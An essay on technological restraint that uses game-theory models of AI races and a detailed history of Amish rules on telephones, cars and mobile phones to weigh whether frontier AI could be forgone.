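# What communities that deliberately limited technologies reveal about forgoing advanced AI

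## What does it mean to forgo a technology, and why is it hard?

Technological restraint means choosing not to develop, own or use a technology that one could have and would gain from. The practice is old and has appeared in very different societies. Amish churches in North America restrict telephones and cars. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, made fewer guns than it could have. In the twentieth century, many states renounced biological and chemical weapons, and most of the states able to build nuclear weapons did not build them.

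Proposals to treat artificial intelligence the same way date back to at least 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy, worried about AI among other emerging technologies, called for the "relinquishment" of those that are too dangerous (Maas, *Paths Untaken*, 2022). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all economically useful work) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public wants it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), most critics object that such a ban isn't feasible, because each state has a reason to carry on even if everyone would be better off stopping.

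### What counts as restraint

Non-adoption is restraint by users, who decline a technology that other people already make and use. Abandonment means giving up a technology after having built or used it. The United States, for example, seeded clouds during the Vietnam War and later gave up military weather control. Delay is restraint that ends, whether or not that was the plan, on a date or when some condition is met. Maas reserves the word "restraint" for decisions to hold back indefinitely, which excludes delay. For AI it is more useful to count delay as restraint, because the best-known proposals are delays. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, and the 2025 statement called for a ban that would lift once its conditions were met.

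By a strict test, a group has forgone a technology if it could have adopted it, would have gained from it, and held back for years.

Much of what looks like restraint is inability. Leonardo da Vinci envisioned flight by airscrew, an example Sandberg uses in *Differential Technology Development*, but he had no engine, so he did not forgo the helicopter. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it.

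Restraint can be hard to tell from lack of interest. Most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg attributes the bans' success to very low demand. Maas credits treaties with ending military weather control, but Sandberg points out that cloud seeding was limited and unreliable, which would mean that militaries gave up little. The success of a ban on a technology of little use doesn't show that a ban on a useful one would succeed. Duration also matters, because a pause of a few weeks requires little sacrifice and leaves no time for rivals and temptations to appear.

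The research group AI Impacts runs a similar but narrower search. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor passed up substantial value because of harms that would fall on someone else, and the group also tries to estimate that value in money. A companion list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, puts the value of nuclear power to the countries that turned away from it at one to ten billion dollars a year. This is an order-of-magnitude guess at the value forgone, which is the right quantity to estimate. AI Impacts' definition excludes a state that scraps a weapon out of fear for its own cities, but any comparison with AI should include such cases because the disasters people fear from AI would also harm its builders.

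### Who could forgo frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. These models keep improving, so a group that turns down today's best model may meet the same abilities in an ordinary product a year later. Building and running them takes enormous computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Roussel and colleagues think it legitimate to model the contest over frontier AI as one between two states, because so few countries have the necessary compute and talent.

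Forgoing frontier AI would mean something different for users, developers and states. Non-adoption by users is the easiest form to start because a user needs nobody else's agreement. An Amish church can rule on a device for its own members. Smartphones had come to seem a fact of life, as Eisikovits (2024) notes in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, before school districts across the United States began to ban them. But others can still build and use a technology that a user refuses, so refusal may protect a classroom from distraction but can't stop an AI system elsewhere from escaping human control.

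Developers can decline to build a technology, but the usual objection is that someone else will build it instead. Writing for the company Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that a developer can only choose between hastening the full automation of work and waiting for others to bring it about.

States can ban building or using a technology within their borders and keep their own laboratories and armies from doing either, but they cannot impose these limits on a rival state. Both states and developers therefore face competitive pressure, meaning the loss a group expects if it holds back while its rivals do not. Users who compete for jobs or customers face some of this pressure too.

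### The claim that useful technologies always get built

A more general thesis underlies the replacement objection, which Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A neglected capability might arrive by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding might make the direct route require very little effort. The conjecture would be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people never developed an important technology that they could have developed, as permanent restraint would require.

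This claim is weaker than it sounds. It sets no date, so a group that holds back for a century does not contradict it, and Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. Someone who fully accepts the conjecture can still value delay, because even a temporary delay can be worthwhile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates two countries racing to develop AI. Under one set of assumptions, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race at full speed and 27 per cent if both pause for twelve months while continuing safety research. The exact figures are only as reliable as the model.

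Technological determinism is a bolder claim, which Eisikovits describes as the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them. Barnett and colleagues make the strongest current case for it, pointing first to simultaneous discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, an ocean apart and unknown to each other, found the same way of smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues also point to convergence between isolated societies. When Cortés arrived, the Aztecs had irrigated fields, street grids and a tax bureaucracy, after more than ten thousand years of development separate from Europe's.

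When people have held a technology back, Barnett and colleagues look for a substitute that explains why they could. Countries could limit nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but many built nuclear weapons because nothing else does what those weapons do. Human cloning looks to them like a genuine exception, but a weak one, because any competitive advantage from it would take decades to appear.

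Simultaneous discovery shows that hardly any inventor is indispensable, so a developer who quits alone is unlikely to stop a technology. But it cannot show that societies never refuse technologies, because a list of inventions contains only what somebody invented. The argument from substitutes is better because it yields a prediction that restraint should fail wherever a technology gives a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else gives. Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for this prediction because, by Maas's count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

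The main historical objection to determinism is that evidence is missing. Maas argues that people remember the weapons states built and the treaties that failed, while shelved proposals get little mention, if they leave a record at all. Later readers who find one tend to assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Any count of known cases is therefore probably too low, and Maas's own longlist already has about 160 candidates. But the missing records also make candidates harder to confirm than to find. If hardly anyone wrote down why a project stopped, it is hard to show that it would have worked, and so hard to show that anyone gave anything up.

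The prevailing view among scholars of technology is that societies shape their tools, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026). The essay opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technological determinism has real consequences when influential people believe it, whether or not it is true. In a race, a leader who thinks a rival is bound to build a technology will build it too.

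### Two rivals

Take two rivals, A and B, each of which can build a powerful technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. A lone builder gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both build, each gets 1. Whatever B does, A does better by building, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. B reasons the same way, so both build, and each ends up with 1 when each could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use nearly the same payoffs to set out the view of people who want their country to race. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.)

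Now suppose that if one or both sides build, there is a chance *p* of a disaster that lowers each side's payoff by 10. A side that builds alone then expects 4 − 10*p*, which is less than 3 when *p* is above 0.1.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff with no danger | A's expected payoff at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 3 | 3 |
| builds | holds back | 4 | 2 |
| holds back | builds | 0 | −2 |
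| builds | builds | 1 | −1 |

At *p* = 0.2, mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by departing from it alone. Unfortunately, mutual building is also stable. If B builds, A bears the risk whatever it does, and gets −1 by building rather than −2 by holding back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if, and only if, it expects the other to do so.

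How sure does A have to be? Let *q* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B holds back. Holding back is worth 3*q* − 10*p*(1 − *q*) to A, and building is worth 3*q* + 1 − 10*p*. Holding back is the better choice when

*p* × *q* > 0.1.

If the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, A will hold back only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the chance is 12.5 per cent, A has to be more than 80 per cent sure of B. At 10 per cent or below, A gains nothing by holding back, even if B is certain to abstain. And if A puts the odds of B's restraint below one in ten, even certain disaster will not stop A from building, since B will probably cause it anyway. A therefore needs both belief in the danger and trust that B will hold back. B has to believe in the danger too, because if B puts the chance of disaster at only 5 per cent, B will build, and A does better to build as well,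 however frightened it is.

The tipping point depends on the stakes. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at a 10 per cent chance of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. Roussel and colleagues use a richer model in which a state that wins by racing runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states with a winner-takes-all prize and little technical uncertainty, their formulas imply that a state will match its rival's pause once it rates catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It will pause while its rival races only if it rates catastrophe nearly nine times as bad. Between those values, the two states are in an assurance game. The model also allows an outcome that is absent from the symmetrical example, in which a frightened front-runner pauses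 and the laggard races to overtake it.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that racing remains the only equilibrium even when catastrophic risk is taken into account. Part of its reasoning is that actors treat falling behind as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as distant and merely probable. These two attitudes have different effects in the example. Discounting catastrophe amounts to believing that *p* is small, which does bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Dreading defeat makes restraint harder without bringing the dilemma back. If the side left behind loses 10 instead of getting 0, mutual restraint is still stable at *p* = 0.2, but A has to be about 92 per cent sure that B will hold back, up from 50 per cent.

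*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) makes much the same point with an example. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that abstaining carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, with results just as bad. The United States therefore builds. If the chance of China building it fell below 10 per cent, the United States would no longer have this reason to build, even if nobody had changed their mind about the technology. As a remedy, the paper suggests a conditional commitment, which is a credible promise to hold back provided that the other side does.

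The two-rival example assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which is questionable. If each builder has an independent chance *p* of causing the disaster, and *p* is about 0.11 or higher (but short of near-certain disaster), A does better to hold back even if its rival builds, so A no longer needs assurance that the rival will hold back. In the comments under the LessWrong post, its author similarly concedes that mutual restraint may be the only equilibrium over a range of risks if the loser's AI can also cause doom.

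Companies face a version of the same problem. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Danger arises whenever the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety. At low risk, the only equilibrium is racing. At moderate risk, pacing is also an equilibrium, meaning that the leader waits for safety or its rival to catch up, and at high risk it is the only one. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built until they release it, because a firm that stops pacing can open a longer lead before its rival responds. This is the case for verification, in which one party checks that another is keeping a limit.

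Which of these games AI companies and states are in is an open question. The fact that they are racing does not settle it, because people can race by mistake. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) likens them to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates for fear that an enemy will get one first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. The letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, but Germany never made a sustained attempt to build one, as the Technology and Society essay points out.

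## How do Amish churches decide which technologies to accept?

The Amish are probably the best-known people who turn down technologies as a group. They are Anabaptists, Christians who baptise only people old enough to ask for it, and they trace their churches to Jakob Ammann, who led a reform movement in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number in North America at 421,200, counting children, with almost 60 per cent in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana. They live among neighbours who drive cars and carry smartphones, and many run businesses that compete with theirs. They could buy most of the technologies they turn down, and would often make more money by using them.

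The Amish use some modern technology. One Amish man in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, has a propane-powered forklift, hydraulic saws and cordless drills in his shop, and checks his voicemail about four times a day, according to Illinois Public Media's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful*. Change comes informally and from below, a little at a time and often by default. An Amish speaker from the same county, whose talk appears in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference* (2013), said that no council of elders meets to rule on each new device. Ministers do meet twice a year and discuss these matters, but mostly they try to keep things as they are.

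Authority among the Amish rests with the church district, a local congregation that usually has 20 to 40 households, and there is no national headquarters. There were 3,285 districts in 2026. The historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) that oral tradition and the wish to stay on good terms with neighbouring congregations serve some of the functions that a central office serves in other denominations. Practice varies a lot between Amish communities. By 2015 mobile phones had been fairly common around Shipshewana, Indiana, for at least a decade, while the ultraconservative Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York would not speak into any telephone and asked non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them.

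### From trial to rule

Each district has an Ordnung (German for "order"), a body of mostly unwritten rules about dress, work, leisure and technology, which members promise at baptism to obey. Some rules, such as travelling by horse and buggy, are so familiar that nobody needs to discuss them. Members argue about the rest, especially about new devices. A few churches write some rules down. Amish America's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung?* mentions a written list from 1871 in Daviess County, Indiana, then a young settlement. Migrants to a new settlement often bring different understandings of the rules, so a written list helps to avoid confusion.

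Amish people usually try a new tool before their leaders rule on it, according to Donald Kraybill, a scholar of the Amish at Elizabethtown College. The Lancaster speaker gave an example of why people try new tools. In the 1970s the price of farms there doubled and tripled in less than fifteen years, so parents could no longer buy a farm for each son. Sons went into building, metalwork and shopkeeping instead, which required equipment they hadn't needed for a herd of twenty or thirty cows.

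During the trial, people discuss how practical the technology is and look at what neighbouring districts do. A deli owner in the Illinois Public Media story follows the advice to be neither the first in the neighbourhood to adopt a technology nor the last. Much of this discussion is public. Lindsay Ems, a media scholar who did her fieldwork in Indiana, recalled in Publishers Weekly's *Touring the Tech-Adjacent World of the Amish* that the businesses she visited had no closed offices, so when she asked an owner about a contested device, fifteen or twenty workers might hear the answer. After some months or years, the new practice may have become ordinary, or the church may ask the people who adopted it to pull back.

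The church holds a formal review twice a year, at a council meeting about two weeks before the spring and autumn communion services. Only baptised members may attend. The bishop goes over the Ordnung from memory, with help from the ministers and the deacon. A reader whose son joined an Amish church in Ohio says, in a comment under Amish America's *Council Meeting in the Amish Church*, that the ministers then go round the room and each member whispers a set statement of agreement to them. If serious problems remain, the church might not hold communion, which is the high point of the Amish year.

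Most of the deciding happens before this meeting. According to Nolt, the burden of proof is always on change, and the formal discussion usually just reaffirms long-standing custom. Members have a lot of freedom where there is little custom to reaffirm. For instance, a district may renew its ban on telephones in the home without settling how far from the house a shared telephone has to stand. A new technology that no rule covers can therefore spread for quite a while before anybody has to make the case for it.

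Accounts differ on who makes the final decision. Nolt writes that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, although only men can lead, and that anecdotal evidence suggests women's opinions have been decisive in some cases. By this account, a bishop cannot decide for the church, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay ratifying something new or ignore it while it spreads. Kraybill, however, says that leaders ultimately determine what is acceptable. An Amish man in northern Indiana, answering a question for Amish America, said that the bishop, ministers and deacon settle disputes among themselves. There are more than three thousand districts, so each of these descriptions may well be right somewhere.

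*Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) recounts a dispute, studied by Dachang Cong, over kerosene refrigerators in northern Indiana in the 1980s. Church members generally wanted the refrigerators, but some leaders did not. Many churches adopted them, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left to form a stricter church in southern Michigan. This fits Nolt's view that a bishop controls the pace of change rather than the outcome. However, it is a single case, and one of Ems's informants thought churches in northern Indiana accept technology more readily than those elsewhere.

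Churches can also reverse their decisions. According to another comment on Amish America, the church at Belle Center, Ohio, once made families put away their centrifugal spinners but later allowed them. It also used to allow small lawn tractors for hauling trailers, but banned them after too many appeared on the road, and the owners had to sell them.

### What the churches ask about a tool

Nolt thinks the Amish care less than most people about whether a technology saves time or money, and more about whether it makes individuals self-reliant, since they believe that Christians should depend on one another and on the church. They object to the car, for example, because once a family has free use of one, its members soon go off in different directions, not because they regard it as evil. Buggies keep people close to home because they all go at about ten or twelve miles an hour, and they look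 so similar that nobody has much to show off, according to the Peaceful Societies website's summary of Jameson Wetmore's research.

Amish churches have a different worry about mains electricity. A house with sockets in every room can run any appliance, so the decision to accept the next one seems already made. The churches prefer to decide on each appliance first and then find a way to power it. Many have settled on batteries for clocks, naphtha gas for lamps and propane for refrigerators.

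Accepting a machine can protect the community better than refusing it. As carpentry became more industrial, Amish shops could not compete using hand tools. If the shops had failed, their workers might have taken jobs with outsiders, away from fellow believers. Churches therefore allowed powered tools such as belt sanders, but had them run on compressed air. Jameson Wetmore, in *We're becoming a bit more Amish*, sees a second motive for this choice. He suggests that the Amish like to adapt technology in their own way so that they remain visibly different from everyone else. Compressed air also limits what people can run. One minister remarked that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television on it. Some districts now permit inverters, which supply ordinary current from a diesel engine for adding machines and similar equipment but could also power a television.

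A church can often judge what a device will do to its members by looking at what it has already done to other people. Wetmore thinks the Amish blame the car for much of the loosening of ties in the towns around them, and he suggests that they use the rest of society as an experiment. This is an advantage of not adopting a technology, but it depends on someone else going first, so the developer of a new technology doesn't have it.

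### Limits short of a ban

Few technologies are completely off limits to all Amish. Television is one, and almost all groups rule out air travel. More often, a church permits a technology under conditions, commonly that members may use it but not own it. Amish people hire drivers and accept lifts, but do not own cars. A shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but live in a house without them.

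Outsiders often call this hypocrisy. Nolt replies that the rule is meant to limit control of the machine rather than contact with it, because a man who has to ask for a lift depends on somebody else and can't drive off whenever he likes. One of Ems's informants, a businessman she calls Amos, similarly says that going through trusted outsiders makes it harder for him to use a technology in ways he shouldn't. The argument works well for hired drivers but less well for business partnerships. If a non-Amish partner holds 51 per cent of a company, the company may operate well outside the Ordnung. The Amish partner has given up control, as Nolt says, but still gains from the technology. When one of Amos's co-owners proposed bringing in a majority owner from outside, the attraction was that the business could become more high-tech.

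Rules also loosen with distance from the home. Homes have strict rules because children grow up there and because the Amish hold Sunday worship, weddings and funerals in them. Schools are stricter still, and most have nothing more advanced than a clock, a heating stove and a hand pump for water. Barns and workshops have more equipment than homes, and distant building sites have the most. A church that forbids a woodworker to use power tools in his home workshop might let a contractor use them on houses he builds for outsiders.

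When borrowing a device or keeping it at a distance is not enough, the Amish alter it or buy one already altered for them. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems describes a furniture maker whose customers had moved their orders online. He did not use the internet, so he signed up for a service that delivers emails to his fax machine. The service is much slower than ordinary email, and Ems thinks the inconvenience is deliberate. Some businesses also use computers built without internet access.

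### The telephone in Lancaster County

The process behind these rules could be messy, as it was with the telephone, even though the rules look well thought out when a minister or a sympathetic scholar explains them.

Telephone service reached the city of Lancaster in 1879, but most farmers had to wait until Bell's key patents expired in 1893 and competitors moved in. Umble (2003), in *Sinful Network or Divine Service*, counts fourteen telephone companies founded or developed in the county between 1898 and 1912. Some farmers built their own lines by running wire between fence posts. Four to six households might share one of these party lines, and anyone on it could pick up a receiver and listen. A local journalist wrote that the telephone rendered "a divine service" in sickness and emergencies, while a tract that circulated in the region called it "a sinful network".

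Some families in the Old Order Amish, the traditional horse-and-buggy branch, had telephones installed. The Old Order Amish keep few written records, so what happened next is known largely from memory. *Shunning The Telephone*, in Invention & Technology, quotes an Old Order man's account. In his account, two women were gossiping on the telephone around 1910 about a third, who happened to be listening on her own telephone and heard what they said. The quarrel went to the church, where the bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones like that, they had better not have them.

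Some members put their telephones away, but others refused. In 1910 the church split and lost a fifth of its members. Old Order Amish remember the telephone as a principal cause, while the people who left, later known as the Beachy Amish, say they objected more to shunning, the practice of avoiding those whom the church has expelled. An Old Order man also supposed that there were other issues, so the telephone rule alone does not explain the loss.

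The clergy decided to abandon the telephone in the middle of a dispute. They already had broader objections, but it took the dispute to turn these into a rule. They thought the telephone was unnecessary, encouraged pride and individualism, and led to association with outsiders. Nolt adds that a telephone call lacks the dress, gestures and silences that give speech its meaning in a small community.

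The neighboring Old Order Mennonites, who also kept to horses and buggies, had the same telephone companies and many of the same worries as the Amish, but they let lay members have telephones. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, had preached against owning telephones, and in August 1905 he told members not to own shares in telephone companies. In 1907 the oldest and most conservative deacon in the district begged him to avoid a split. Martin gave way, and his church barred only its clergy from having telephones. The two churches probably differed less over the dangers of the telephone than over how much division they would accept to keep it out.

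The Amish soon went back to using telephones after the ban. A telephone was useful in some situations, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved theirs closer to their shops. Even so, Nolt found Amish shops that advertised 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, because the owner would be standing beside an outdoor telephone then. Over the century, the Lancaster Amish came to accept the telephone as a business tool while still keeping it out of the house.

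### The mobile phone

Mobile phones entered Amish life through this arrangement. In the early 1990s, Amish builders began carrying them while working on new housing developments that had no landlines yet. The step seemed small because churches already accepted telephones for business and away from home. One man told Nolt that mobile phones became "okay 2.0". The recession around 2009 strengthened the case for carrying them, because competition for customers grew and an owner who could not be reached might lose the job.

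By then, however, the cell phone had gained text messaging and a camera, and after 2007 it increasingly offered fast internet access. Amish churches already had a taboo on the internet, which they associated with television, cinema and video games, and members could now carry it into the house in a pocket. Supporters still argued that the phone was a business tool, that members used it away from home and that several subcontractors could share one. The same had been true of acceptable landlines. Critics, including some business owners, answered that the resemblance was superficial and that internet access made the phone a different thing.

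In 2014 Amish parents in Lancaster asked a businessman who had given up his own mobile phone to speak to their teenagers, many of whom had one. He warned them about pornography and social media, but thought the deeper danger was isolation. He believed people need a church's help to make consistently good choices, and a personal phone with internet access leaves each person to choose in private.

A ban on cars is easier to enforce than a ban on smartphones because cars are harder to hide, as the historian David Weaver-Zercher observes in *Tech-savvy Amish* (2022), his review of Ems's book in Anabaptist World. A bishop who tells a member to put a smartphone away cannot easily know whether the member has thrown it out or just put it in a drawer. Wetmore makes the same point about rules that people can break without getting caught. Secrecy also interferes with the earlier stage, in which a few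 members try a tool and the others watch. The church can see that a family with a car is home less often, but it may never learn how a phone affects the person who carries it.

Smartphones are also hard to regulate because they do so many things. A church leader whom Ems calls Leon had no objection to a plain mobile phone for work, but regarded one with a camera and internet access as a toy. His distinction between devices is clear, but a work-only rule is difficult to apply to anything that fits in a pocket. Amos used his phone for business, but also to discuss the evening's plans with his wife and whether to pick up a bag of ice. In another home, Ems saw a phone charger rigged to a car battery beside the couple's bed, a few feet from the baby's crib. She suggests that Amish rule-making may suit devices with limited functions, and that for smartphones churches may have to rely more on teaching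 people how to behave.

Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones although their churches forbade it. One minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. Ems sees this as members adapting tools to their needs while respecting shared values, and considers even discreet use a mark of respect. Weaver-Zercher is unconvinced, and compares it to a son who respects his father's values by breaking the rules only when his father isn't looking. He describes a tacit bargain in which ministers preach against phones and computers but do little to stop business owners from using them, as long as the owners keep them out of the way. Ems mostly interviewed business owners and church leaders, and the owners have the most to gain from a phone, so her interviews can't show how common the practice is among all Amish.

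On visits to Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania in 2015, Nolt found church districts whose members had replaced their mobile phones with a wireless home phone, a box that connects an ordinary cordless telephone to the mobile network. It can run on a battery, so a builder can take it to work, but it cannot send texts, show video or use a data plan. Ems studied an Indiana settlement with a similar "black-box phone", where about a hundred building crews left for work each day. The crews powered the phone from a vehicle's cigarette lighter, and one version was carried in a plywood box. Each crew shared a phone, and anyone nearby could hear the conversation.

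The districts accepted the wireless phones despite the risk that people could carry a conventional handset into the house more easily than the old telephone at the end of the lane. They preferred this risk to a device that nobody else could see or hear. Ministers in the settlement with the black-box phone hoped it would make personal mobile phones unnecessary, but most Amish communities were still far from settling the question when Nolt wrote.

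## Why have Amish limits lasted, and what do they cost?

The Amish population has kept growing even though some members quietly break the rules on phones. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which compiles the standard figures, estimates that the population grew by 32 per cent between 2017 and 2026 and that it doubles about every twenty years. The Amish had 200 church districts in 1951, according to the Young Center's *Population Growth*, and they added 171 in the year to June 2026 alone. Most of their limits on technology are about a century old. Before then, many rural Amish used much the same tools as their neighbours, according to Peaceful Societies' summary of Wetmore's work.

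Outsiders have expected the limits to fail. In 1932 Lyle Fletcher, a geography student at Ohio State University, ended a thesis on the Amish of Holmes County, Ohio, with "sincere doubts" that their society could continue now that cars and good roads had reached it. The settlement had 13 districts in 1920 and has well over 200 today, according to Amish America's *6 Things You Probably Didn't Know About Ohio's Largest Amish Community*.

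Growth is weaker evidence for the limits than it looks, because so much of it comes from births. Cory Anderson, a demographer at Penn State, finds that the typical Amish woman has 6.1 children, that about 85 per cent of people born Amish stay, and that only 154 outsiders have joined in the past seventy or eighty years. At those rates, about 5.2 of each woman's children stay Amish. If only half stayed, that would still be about three per woman, and the population would still grow. The share who stay is therefore a better test than growth of whether the Amish can live with their rules.

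Some of the durability that the population figures seem to show also comes from how the Amish are counted. The Young Center includes only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so a church that accepts the car is no longer counted as Amish, as happened with the Beachy Amish. This could soon matter in Lancaster County, where several new factions have formed in recent years, some much more progressive than others. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) points out that any faction adopting motor vehicles would drop out of the count.

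### What holds the limits in place

A child of Amish parents is not a member of the church. At about sixteen, young people begin a period called Rumspringa ("running around"), when they spend time with friends largely unsupervised by their parents or the church. They have not yet promised to keep the Ordnung, so they can try things it forbids. Eventually each must decide whether to be baptised, which is a promise for life.

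The Amish penalty for leaving is heavier after baptism than before it. Someone who is never baptised sees less of family and community and gets less help from them. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) reports that a baptised member who leaves faces excommunication and shunning, which often cut the person off completely. People with serious doubts therefore have good reason to leave before baptism, and most who take the vow intend to keep it.

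The Quakers also once had plain dress and strict rules, but they lost them. Hickey (2011), in *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish*, argues that the Quakers were strict and lenient at the wrong times. Quaker children were members by birth, so they had no trial period and made no adult decision to join. Teenagers who broke the rules could be disowned, but many disowned Quakers kept close ties with their community and found they had lost little. As young people left during the nineteenth century, some Quaker communities relaxed their rules to keep them, while others refused and died out. Hickey doesn't think an adult vow would necessarily have saved the old Quaker ways, since Quakers spoke English and lived much more like their neighbours than the Amish do now.

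Enforcement is easiest when everyone can see a breach. Ems summarises Dachang Cong's study of an Indiana dispute over kerosene refrigerators, which suggests that churches could give way partly because only visitors to the kitchen would see one. Cong thought members would not give up features such as buggies, plain clothes and horses in the fields, all of which are visible from the road. Clothes also help with enforcement. Amos, the businessman in Ems's study, said that his make it harder to turn up in places where he probably shouldn't be.

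Members who leave the church lose material support as well as friends, including help with medical bills and possibly access to cheap loans. Shortly before Ems's visit, a fire destroyed the building housing one of Amos's businesses, and fellow church members put up a new one within days. Amish rules often forbid commercial health insurance, so members pay one another's medical bills. When an accident in 1982 paralysed a brother of the writer Ira Wagler, who grew up Amish in Iowa, an appeal in the magazine *Family Life* raised enough to cover about $80,000 of medical costs. According to MIT Technology Review, Amish businesses often use their profits to make cheap loans to other members.

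Members who dislike a rule can move to another settlement instead of breaking the rule or leaving the Amish. Between 14 and 20 per cent of the adult children in the Geauga settlement, in north-east Ohio, moved to another Amish settlement. Greksa and Korbin had no direct evidence of their motives, but suspect that many wanted a stricter or looser Ordnung, as well as cheaper land. Sometimes a whole group moves. In 1912 a conflict over telephones divided the Amish around Kalona, Iowa, and many families who wanted change left for a looser church. Two years later, seven families who wanted more discipline moved to Buchanan County and began what is now one of the largest and strictest Amish affiliations (sets of districts that share an Ordnung).

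The horse-and-buggy Mennonites of Lancaster County settled the question of the car in much the same way. In May 1927, after years of argument, half of one congregation refused communion wine from Bishop Moses Horning because he had endorsed the car. Opponents of the car formed their own church with about 500 members. By 2006 it had about 8,000 and was keeping at least 95 per cent of its young people, according to *Horse-and-Buggy Mennonites* (Kraybill and Hurd, 2006). A split like this is painful, but it leaves each side with members who agree about the rule, and a church that accepts a technology doesn't oblige any other church to follow.

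### Does strictness keep people in?

Stricter churches keep more of their children. In Ohio in 2005, the very conservative Andy Weaver Amish kept 97 per cent of their children, the Old Order 86 per cent and the less conservative New Order 60 per cent. Hickey reports these figures from *An Amish Paradox*, a study of the Holmes County settlement by Charles Hurst and David McConnell.

The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1994 that demanding churches are strong because their demands drive away half-hearted members, who would otherwise enjoy the group's benefits while contributing little. The theory may well be right about the Amish, but the Ohio figures can't establish that strict rules produce loyalty, because the Ohio churches differ in several ways at once.

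Shunning is the most obvious of these differences. The Andy Weaver group began in 1952 in a dispute over how strictly to shun, and for about thirty years its technology differed little from that of the Old Order, according to Amish America's *Who are the Andy Weaver Amish?*. The Lancaster Amish shun just as strictly but accept far more technology, and they also seem to keep most of their children. Greksa and Korbin cite interviews with 61 Lancaster women in 1962 and 1972, when fewer than 10 per cent of the women's children had left. Perhaps rules about leaving affect retention more than rules about technology do. Two groups are too few to settle the question, but they show that technology might not explain the difference between retention rates of 97 and 60 per cent.

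Leaving is also a bigger change for some Amish children than for others. Donald Kraybill explains in MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* that progressive Amish families already live much like members of Amish-type churches that allow cars, so their children would have to change little to join one. Children from very strict homes would have to change more and are less prepared for life outside. Hickey adds that strict groups teach their children that failing to join the church leads to hell. High retention in such groups could reflect fear or a lack of options as much as contentment. Restless parents may also move to looser churches, which would then end up with the children who were most likely to leave anyway.

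Changes over time also fit the simple theory poorly. In Geauga, about 30 per cent of people born between 1928 and 1937 left the Amish, but only about 5 per cent of those born between 1958 and 1967 did. These figures are rough because Greksa and Korbin worked from a church directory and could not confirm that everyone they counted as having left had done so. Meanwhile, the settlement was becoming less strict about work. Factory work had once been grounds for excommunication, but men were now leaving farms for factories, where they met outsiders every day. Greksa and Korbin suggest that the rest of America changed even faster, so the Amish became more distinct from their neighbours while relaxing some of their own rules.

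Leaving also runs in families. In 60 per cent of Geauga families whose eldest child left, at least one younger child left too, compared with 15 per cent of families whose eldest stayed. These families lived in the same settlement, so the strictness of the affiliation can't explain much of the gap.

Strict churches also have more children, so they would grow faster than other Amish churches even if strictness had no effect on anyone's decision to stay. The 2025 Holmes County directory implies 7.8 births per woman among the Andy Weaver Amish, 6.1 in the Old Order and 5.8 in the New Order. At 2005 retention rates, about 7.6 children per woman would stay in the Andy Weaver churches, compared with about 3.5 in the New Order. If a similar gap persists, the strictest churches will make up a growing share of the Amish population.

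### Where the limits gave way

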